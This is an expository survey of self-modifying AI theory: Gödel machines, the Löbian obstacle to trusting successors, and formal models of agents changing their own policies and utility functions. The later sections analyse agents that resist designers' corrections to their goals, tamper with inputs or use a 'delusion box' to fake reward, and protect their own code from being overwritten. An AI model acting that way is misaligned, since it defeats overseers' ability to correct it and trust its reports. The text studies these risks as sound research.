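| Uncertainty and strings | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory were 010 at the start |
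| Utility | The goal is the expected total reward |

The initial-state axioms let the machine reason about its own code, including the proof searcher. The software can contain a description of itself for the same reason a quine can print itself.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques and divides its time among them as Levin search does. A short technique can produce a long proof, for example by repeating one argument for a thousand cases. Hutter's algorithm, which lists proofs in order of length, would reach such a proof much later.

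A technique can change the current proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, delete a theorem, or record part of the machine's memory as a theorem. Since none of them can add an invalid step, the machine does not have to check finished proofs. Another instruction stores `switchprog`, a candidate program that would rewrite $p$.

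### The target theorem

The machine runs `switchprog` only after proving a target theorem about it. In words, the theorem says that running `switchprog` now has higher expected utility than leaving $p$ as it is and continuing to search. In symbols,

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is a single bit in memory, which starts at 0. $s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit}(t_1)=1)$ means the machine's state at time $t_1$ with that bit set to 1. The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because the machine needs time to recognise the theorem and make the switch. If enough time remains, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and transfers control to `switchprog`, which may overwrite all of $p$, including the proof searcher.

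Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Rewrite A would earn 2 per step. If the machine keeps searching, it will eventually find rewrite B, which earns 3 per step. Ignoring the time that switching takes, the totals depend on when it finds B and on whether A keeps the proof searcher:

| Choice | B found after 100 steps | B found after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to A and delete the searcher | 2,000 | 2,000 |
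| Keep searching, then switch to B | 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 | 600 + 1,200 = 1,800 |
| Switch to A, keep the searcher, then switch to B | 200 + 2,700 = 2,900 | 1,200 + 1,200 = 2,400 |

If the search for B takes 100 steps, the target theorem is true for the version of A that keeps the searcher but false for the version that deletes it, even though the latter would double the machine's income. If the search takes 600 steps, even switching to the version without a searcher is better than waiting for B. But if the machine would soon find the version of A that keeps the searcher, waiting is worth more than 1,800, and the theorem may again be false for the version without one.

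Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this. It states that whenever the machine rewrites itself, the rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative, because not switching includes every rewrite the searcher would find and install later. The machine therefore cannot accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. An alternative target theorem replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine accepts any rewrite it can prove is at least as good as waiting.

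The proof of the optimality theorem is short because the target theorem already states nearly the whole conclusion. Proving a target theorem is the hard part, since it requires an argument about everything the machine might otherwise do. The argument only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, the gain may be easy to prove.

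### What the optimality theorem does not promise

The guarantee holds only relative to the axioms. Schmidhuber assumes that they are consistent, but they also have to be true. A consistent set of axioms could include the false claim that pressing a certain lever earns the highest possible reward forever. The machine might then prove that it should press the lever as fast as possible and delete everything else, including the proof searcher, which would leave it no way to correct the mistake. If the axioms were true, the same deletion could be the right decision.

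The utility function limits the guarantee in a similar way. The machine can rewrite that function too, but only after proving that the new version is better according to the old one. If the designer's function leaves out something important, the proofs won't account for it.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change. The machine must ignore every rewrite it cannot prove useful, and a real machine must also ignore those whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber accepts that some environments and utility functions make every target theorem unprovable. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of the function a program computes. This worries him less because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life encounters only a limited number of events.

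*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule based on proof can miss infinitely many improvements. In the paper's example, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. An improvement replaces a program that scores 0 with one that scores 1. Running the new program can confirm its score, but the old one may score 0 because it runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this in every case. No program can therefore list all the true improvements and nothing else. A program could, however, list everything a proof-checking rule accepts, so the rule must miss some improvements. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only a finite number, adding them to the list would complete it.

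### Attempts to build one

There appears to be no complete working Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented a conference paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, in 2011, but Steunebrink still described an actual implementation as "ongoing work" in a 2013 interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He told the interviewer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, that programmers once used self-modifying code to save memory, then mostly gave it up because it caused errors. He hoped that better automated reasoning would let a machine decide for itself when and how to modify its code safely.

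*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. A trained network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and we seldom have axioms for its environment. The objection is stronger now, because language models also came from statistical learning.

Later systems named after the Gödel machine often don't require proof that a change is an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires statistical evidence instead and limits the total risk of error over a series of changes. Its experiments used numerical and synthetic problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding agent, relies on test results.

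### Trusting a successor's proofs

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble accepting another agent of the same kind. Researchers call this the tiling problem, because agents that keep approving successors like themselves resemble repeated floor tiles. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that wants to be sure its future selves will help with its goals. In a harder version, the agent has to build a successor more intelligent than itself.

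The agent usually cannot predict everything its successor will do. If it could, it would gain little from a more intelligent successor. Reasoning about a successor whose actions one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent can still be confident in its successor, just as a person can be confident that a chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. In the first paper on tiling agents, published in 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore required an agent to base its trust on general properties of its successor.

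If an agent and its successor both act only on proofs, the agent can try to show with a general argument that the successor is safe. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe, and whatever it proves is true, so all its actions will be safe. The second premise is the difficult one, because the agent has to prove that its successor's formal system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements. If both agents use the same system, the agent has to prove its own system sound.

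Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "PA proves $\varphi$". Löb's theorem says that

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then PA proves } \varphi$$

The statement $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that if PA proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. People who trust PA believe this for every $\varphi$, but PA can prove it only when it can prove $\varphi$ itself. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which keeps Hutter's algorithm from accepting itself, is the special case where $\varphi$ is a contradiction, because $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ then means that PA is consistent.

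The proof relies on three facts. If PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in PA. PA proves that $\Box(\alpha \to \beta)$ and $\Box\alpha$ together imply $\Box\beta$. And PA proves $\Box\alpha \to \Box\Box\alpha$ for every $\alpha$. We now assume that PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.

1. Construct a sentence $\psi$ that says "if PA proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". PA then proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$. A sentence can refer to itself in this way by the same trick that lets a program obtain its own code.
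2. Suppose $\Box\psi$. Then PA proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, and it also proves $\Box\psi$, so it proves $\varphi$. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which means it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
3. By the assumption, $\Box\varphi$ implies $\varphi$, so PA proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
4. But that is what $\psi$ says, so PA proves $\psi$, and therefore $\Box\psi$.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give $\varphi$.

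The difficulty this creates for agents is called the Löbian obstacle. It also affects a Gödel machine that tries to replace its proof searcher with a slightly different one. Schmidhuber is right that a proof of the target theorem covers all later rewrites that depend on the present one. But the obvious way to find such a proof is to argue that the new searcher will make only useful rewrites because it will prove them useful first. That argument works only if the new searcher's proofs are sound, and the machine cannot prove this if both searchers use the same axioms.

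Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs play a game in which each can cooperate or defect, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. PA can prove from their code that if PA proves they both cooperate, then they do. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length and obtains the same result once the limit is high enough, so Löb's theorem still matters for agents restricted to proofs of realistic length. In this game, the players' proofs cause the cooperation they predict, whereas in the tiling problem, a proof that a successor is safe does not make it safe.

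### The chocolate problem

A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, reduces the obstacle to a toy problem. A program X must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether, given the source code of another program Y, it accepts Y as its successor. X is safe if it answers yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on. X can consult an oracle that reports whether PA proves a given statement, which removes any limit on computing time and leaves only the problem of trust.

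Let $S(Y)$ mean "Y is safe" and $\Box$ mean "PA proves". Suppose X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if $\Box S(Y)$ holds. If PA is sound, X is safe but refuses an exact copy of itself.

1. To accept itself, X needs PA to prove $S(X)$.
2. $S(X)$ implies that every program X accepts is safe. PA would therefore prove $\Box S(Y) \to S(Y)$ for every program Y.
3. Let N be a program that says no to chocolate. PA would prove $\Box S(N) \to S(N)$.
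4. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove $S(N)$.
5. PA can also work out what N answers and so prove that N is not safe. PA would then be inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, X rejects itself as a successor. It also rejects a faster program that follows the same rule, because steps 2 to 5 apply to that program too.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, proposed a rule that avoids this. X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts no successor that X would refuse. This X accepts itself, because PA can prove from X's code that X always says yes to chocolate, and X obviously accepts no successor that X would refuse. Neither step relies on PA's soundness, so Löb's theorem does not block the proof. X can also accept a faster version of itself if PA can prove that both make the same decisions.

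An outside observer who trusts PA can show that this X is safe. If X accepts Y, then Y answers yes to chocolate. If Y accepts Z, then X would have accepted Z too, so Z also answers yes. Z in turn accepts only programs that X would accept, so the same reasoning applies to every later successor. This argument cannot be completed in PA because its first step assumes that PA is sound. X therefore never proves that it is safe, only that its successor would add no risk.

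The drawback is that the set of acceptable successors can never grow. If a successor could recognise as safe even one program that X would reject, X would have to reject that successor. A more capable agent often differs from X in this way.

The post compares several other rules:

| X accepts Y if | Does X accept itself? | Is X safe, if PA is sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | Yes |
| Y has the same source code as X | Yes | Yes |
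| PA proves that Y is safe | No | Yes |
| PA proves "if X is safe, then Y is safe" | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves that Y says yes and accepts only what X accepts | Yes | Yes |

The rule "if X is safe, then Y is safe" accepts every program, including N, although it sounds cautious. Suppose PA proves that X accepts N. PA also proves that a safe program accepts only safe successors, so it proves that if X is safe, then N is safe. By its own rule, X then accepts N. So PA proves "if it is provable that X accepts N, then X accepts N", and by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts N. Since PA is sound, X does accept N.

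Under the rule that counts steps, a program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate and in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate. X cannot lose in one step, so neither can any Y it accepts. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and so on. Unlike the rule that requires identical code, this one accepts modified versions of X, along with every program that PA proves safe. According to the post, it also accepts at least one program that Dai's rule refuses.

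*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, still requires a safety proof but changes the definition of safety. A program is now good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. Let $G$ denote this property, and let X accept Y exactly when $\Box G(Y)$ holds. To prove $G(X)$, PA has to show that $\Box G(Y)$ implies $\Box G(Y)$, which is trivial, so X accepts itself. The new X also accepts the program that looks for ordinary safety proofs and rejects its own copy.

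According to the post, the repair is brittle. X refuses a program that accepts Y after proving that $G(Y)$ is provable, because PA cannot in general infer "provable" from "provably provable". Anyone who trusts PA can see that this refusal is unnecessary. The idea is older than the post, as the post acknowledges, and it works because X and its successors search for proofs in nearly the same way.

### Weaker theories and restricted successors

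Another way around the obstacle is to have each successor use a weaker formal system. Let $T_0$ be PA, and let $T_1$ be PA plus axioms that whatever PA proves is true. Define $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way, and $T_3$ from $T_2$. An agent using $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses PA. After these three replacements, the agent can no longer approve a successor in this way. Starting with a higher $T_n$ allows more replacements, but still only finitely many.

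Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents that avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. But a consistent theory still cannot prove the soundness of a theory as strong as itself, so the sequences do not show how an agent could trust a successor with stronger axioms.

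Parametric polymorphism, an approach due to Benja Fallenstein, lets every agent use the same theory. The theory $T$ has an extra symbol $\kappa$, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For every statement $\varphi$ that may depend on $\kappa$, it has the axiom

$$\text{if } \kappa > 0 \text{ and } T \text{ proves } \varphi(\kappa), \text{ then } \varphi(\kappa - 1)$$

Suppose an agent acts only if $T$ proves that the action keeps everyone safe for $\kappa$ days, and it wants to hand control to a successor with the same rule tomorrow. The axiom lets it conclude that the successor's actions will keep everyone safe for $\kappa - 1$ days from tomorrow. If today is also safe, that makes $\kappa$ days, which satisfies the rule. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, without the theory ever getting weaker.

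The theory is consistent because the new axioms are vacuously true when $\kappa$ is 0. If they are true for one value of $\kappa$, they are true for the next, so an outside observer can conclude that everyone stays safe for any number of days. The method requires a goal that divides into steps like this, and it gives the agent no reason to trust a successor that adopts stronger axioms.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* also considers a successor that may think but not act. The successor looks for plans and arguments, and the original agent acts only on those it accepts. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some of the code cannot be changed. That protected code is then an ultimate program, and it can benefit from a better proposer without having to trust it. However, the machine cannot improve its standard of proof, and it can act only as fast as the original can check the successor's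 arguments.

Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences, because they satisfy the conditions of Löb's theorem and also assume some form of self-trust. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this. Any such logic must weaken at least one of the assumptions behind the contradiction, so its agents cannot draw some conclusions that the standard logics allow.

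### Probability instead of proof

An agent may avoid the obstacle if it only has to believe that its successor is probably safe. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that such agents tile.

Small risks still add up. If each successor has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that 100 in a row are all safe is only 37%. A reply to *Working through a small tiling result* suggests making the allowed risk shrink with each generation. If it starts at 1% and halves every time, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however long the chain. The post's author answers that this doesn't explain why the agent should trust the probabilities, which come from its own reasoning.

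*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some positive results for agents that maximize expected utility using updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have committed to before it knew its situation. In the simplest result, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Suppose a robot can rewire itself today so that it will press a green button tomorrow, or only pretend to rewire itself and press the button anyway. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the robot has no reason to prefer the modification.

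This result shows little about trust, because the robot chooses all its later actions in advance. Demski and colleagues therefore consider an agent that chooses each action only when the time comes and does not know its later choices. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button on two occasions, and the second time it does not remember the first. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it presses red. This agent could gain by rewriting itself, so the theorem needs an assumption that excludes such problems.

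Demski and colleagues prove from that assumption and several others that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that each modification changes only one future choice, and that the agent knows what rule it will use to make that choice. The assumption they find hardest to defend is that the agent does not underestimate how good its best later choice will be, even though it does not yet know what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

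*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, a modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most the same amount. An agent that could be wrong by 3 units, for example, might still rewrite itself for an apparent gain of 2. To rule this out in the long run, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and at the same rate for all the modifications it could make, but the argument does not show that this will happen.

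These agents also have to reason about calculations they have not finished. Logical induction, a method from 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities so that a bookmaker with limited computing power cannot easily exploit them. The method also has a form of self-trust. Roughly, given that its later version will assign a statement a probability of 70%, its current probability for that statement approaches 70% in the long run. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an agent may have to decide on a successor long before they become reliable.

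The early probabilities cause particular trouble for updateless agents, which are supposed to act on commitments they would have made at the start. Demski and colleagues also point out that the agent has no probability for the description of its own beliefs. At any time, logical induction assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of those statements. This is a problem because the agent's policy has to specify what to do in each state of belief. An unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat addresses this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that with further conditions it would lead to a tiling theorem for agents with limited computing power, but they have not proved one.

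## Accepting a successor by its expected utility

An agent that does not require proof can estimate how much utility each possible successor would earn and switch to the best one. The estimate depends on a utility function, though, and a successor's may differ from the current program's. If a chess program rewrote itself to value long games instead of wins, the new version would rate a long loss highly, while the original would rate it at zero.

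In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also work towards it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three ways an agent might value a change to itself.

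### Three ways to value a change

At each step $t$ in this model, the agent acts in the world and chooses what it will be at the next step. In one version, it chooses its next policy, a rule that maps every history to an action. It picks the policy by name, and the names could be program texts. Some policies would then have no name, because there are more policies than program texts. In the other version, the agent chooses its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, and then acts on it.

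Learning does not count as modification here, because an algorithm that updates its estimates after every reward still follows one fixed policy. The interpreter argument works for the same reason.

Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of each later step. The maximum total discounted utility is $1/(1-\gamma)$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, earning 1 at every step forever gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

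The three value functions differ in which utility function scores the future and in which policy the agent expects to be acting:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1},\pi_{t+2},\dots}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
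\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h_k$ is the history through step $k$, and the subscript of $\mathbb{E}$ gives the policy or policies that the agent expects to choose its later actions. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function $u_t$, but predicts that its present policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself. A realistic agent also uses $u_t$, and predicts what its successors would actually do.

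Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The interface has a bug that lets the agent submit a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent plays one game per step, a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and it wins 60% of its games. If it runs the command, it will stop caring about the moves and win only 10%, starting with the next game. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two options are worth:

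| Agent | Leave the utility function alone | Run the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Runs it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5 | Leaves it alone |

For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal in any environment, because it gives the maximum value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later actions. It is hard to say what the agent would do after the switch. It might not mind being switched off, but Everitt and colleagues worry more that it would care only about surviving to keep its perfect score.

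An ignorant agent gives an option the same value whether or not it involves self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. It also overlooks improvements. It would still value a successor that would win 80% of its games at 6, whereas a realistic agent would value that successor at 0.6 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8. Designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they think of it as standing outside its environment.

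The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a successor would act worse than the original after some observation, choosing it would lower the agent's expected utility now, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. An optimal agent would therefore not choose that successor. Bill Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The new theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

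Everitt and colleagues concede that part of the result is nearly tautological, because they measure performance by the quantity that a realistic agent maximizes. The theorem also starts with an agent that has nothing left to improve and shows that it has no reason to get worse. A program search, however, is useful only to an agent that can still improve.

### What a realistic agent protects

A realistic agent protects its current utility function, including any mistakes in it. If the designers of the chess agent forgot to give credit for draws and later tried to add it, the agent would resist, because under its current utility function the change could only make it win less often. Researchers call an agent that accepts such corrections corrigible. A realistic agent might also switch off its own learning or exploration if these lowered its expected utility.

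The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs. The realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. If the utility function counts reported wins, this is a good plan by the agent's own standard.

The theorem also assumes that the environment does not react to the modification itself. Suppose the owner of a faster computer can read the agent's code and will lend the computer only to agents that value draws. If a realistic agent would win more games with the faster computer, even after its goals changed, it would accept the new utility function because doing so would serve its present goal.

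An agent can also keep its goal without keeping its abilities. The LessWrong wiki's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered an extremely high reward if it rewrites itself into a program that can only repeat one default action. A utility maximizer would accept. For the chess agent, a reward of 1 forever is worth 10, while playing on is worth 6. If a false offer would leave the agent with nothing, it should accept when it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. The simpleton is an end program, so an agent that accepted a false offer could never undo the mistake.

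### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Everitt and colleagues let only the agent change its program. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, earlier considered environments that can also read and write the agent's code. Their agents are versions of AIXI with unlimited computing power, and they support most of their results with informal arguments rather than proofs.

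They first gave each agent a "delusion box", which lets it alter its observations before it receives them. An agent that maximizes reward can set the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability $P$, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if rewards are perfect whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r$ is 0.6, this threshold is about 71%. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, compares this to rats that stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains.

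A reward-maximizing agent that faced no threats could leave the box on forever, but if the environment can rewrite its code, it could lose its reward. Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 while its code is intact and 0 otherwise. In their simplified case, the environment can replace the reward-maximizing agent only with a simpleton that always sets the box to report 0. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its original code is running, so the best way to maximize reward is to protect the code.

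They considered four kinds of agent:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? | What it does if its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The reward it receives | Yes | Acts as a survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, as soon as possible | Yes | Depends on the goal; it may look for a safe place first and then use the box |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its own observations | Yes | Acts much like a survival agent, but has trouble seeing threats |
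| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the environment | Not consistently | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

The prediction-seeking agent has trouble seeing threats because it has to replace everything it observes with something predictable. The reward-maximizing agent only has to replace the reward, so it can keep watching the world. Even a pure survival agent might learn too little. If the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent will eventually avoid that action for good and never find out if it becomes harmless.

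Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since the box gives it no new information about the world. This would solve self-deception, but an agent that values only information has no reason to do most of what people would want it to do.

### When the environment runs the agent

The agents in that paper still run on a separate computer that gives answers instantly. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this assumption in stages. It starts from Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality and has the agent output both an action and its next policy, within fixed limits on steps and memory. Orseau and Ring judge every later policy by one fixed utility function, as Everitt and colleagues do for realistic agents.

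They then have the agent propose its next policy and the environment return the actual one, which may differ because a programmer has updated the code or something has damaged it. No reward-maximizing agent can do as well as every other agent in all such environments, because for any agent there is an environment that reads its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent 1.

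In the last version the environment also carries out the agent's computations. The value of an agent with history $\pi_{<t}$ is then

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula has no separate term for actions, because anything the agent does is part of how the environment changes. The designer's only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which must fit into a given number of bits. After that, $\rho$ does the work of the successor rule $M$.

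Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can come from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. It might have to detect and avoid gliders, and it could move far from its original cells or rebuild itself completely.

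The utility function is part of the designer's definition, and nothing in the square has to represent the aim of keeping the heart alive. The function determines which initial program is best, but later versions of the agent need not compare successors by that standard or any other. They do so only if comparing helps the heart survive.

The equation defines the best initial program but gives no method for finding it. Solving it would require a good model of the universe, which Orseau and Ring say we lack. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a similar model for agents that approve a change only with a proof, so they had to deal with the limits on what a system can prove about itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this difficulty because they evaluate each initial program from outside, and the best one reasons about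 itself only as far as that is useful.

### How small errors grow

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, realistic agents keep their goals because they choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but gives the agents small flaws.

An ε-optimizer is an agent whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. Suppose an agent meets this condition at the start and can then modify itself. Tětek and colleagues proved that by step $t$, its expected utility from that point on may have fallen below what the original policy would get by as much as

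$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is discounting. At step 1, a loss of δ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε now will tolerate a loss of $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ then. The only other limit is the total utility available. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound grows as follows:

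| Step | Largest possible loss from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 and later | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound, in which each policy hands over to the next. With these numbers, the first 44 policies earn 1 per step and the rest earn nothing. Discounted to step 1, the lost utility is $0.9^{44} \times 10$, or about 0.097, so the first policy is within 0.1 of the optimum. By step 45 the loss has grown to 10, which is all the utility the agent could still have earned.

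Greater accuracy delays the collapse, but each tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ adds only 22 steps. The agent can lose everything at step 45 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at step 67 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and at step 89 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For a more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound does not reach the maximum until step 689.

The bound holds on average over what the agent might observe, so in an unlucky case the collapse can come much sooner. If some first observation has a probability of 1%, and the agent earns nothing from step 2 onwards after seeing it, the expected loss at the start is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so the agent still counts as an ε-optimizer for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

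This construction does not require self-modification. By the interpreter argument, one fixed program with a step counter could earn 1 for 44 steps and then stop. The comparison with agents that cannot modify themselves therefore requires those agents to stay within ε of the optimum at every step, not only the first. An agent that keeps its program and re-evaluates its options at each step can meet this condition, because step 45 is no longer distant when the agent reaches it. If the agent has handed over to a careless successor by then, its original accuracy no longer helps.

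Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have something wrong in what they know or value. Their losses have limits that do not grow with time:

| What is wrong | Largest possible loss | Example for an agent with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility at each step is off by up to ε | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 out of 10, if ε = 0.01 |
| Probabilities of observations are off by up to ε | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.65 out of 10, if ε = 0.01 |
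| The discount factor is γ instead of the correct γ* | about $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^k-1}{1-\gamma^*}$ | 87 out of 100, if γ* = 0.99 |

In the last row, $k$ is the number of steps after which the agent gives utility half its initial weight. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, $k$ is about 6.6. The agent cares as much about those first few steps as about all the steps after them, so it may give up nearly all later utility for an early gain.

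These limits are the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. An agent that chooses perfectly by a mistaken standard picks successors that are just as good by that standard, so its mistake stays the same size. When an agent has several of these flaws, the limits add up, and any error in choosing actions brings back the exponential term.

### Do rational agents keep their goals?

Omohundro's argument is sound for an ideal agent that foresees what its successors will do and judges them by its present goals, in a world that does not reward it for changing those goals. Tětek and colleagues show that being close to this ideal is not enough for a long-term guarantee. But they analysed the worst case, and assumed that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it. They do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast.

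How much the deterioration matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If later utility is worth less, the deterioration matters little, because the agent has lost at most ε. Designers more often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they still care what the agent does at step 45. For them, an agent that is nearly optimal by its own discounted measure may be useless or dangerous later.

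Stability is also good only if the agent's goals are good. Agents whose losses stay constant are the most consistent at preserving mistakes in their goals, and people who wanted to correct such an agent would have to overcome its reasons for staying as it is. A less accurate agent might drift away from a bad goal, but just as easily from a good one.

Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew its own judgement was unreliable would be more careful about changing itself. They note that in their model this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

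## Accepting a successor by testing it

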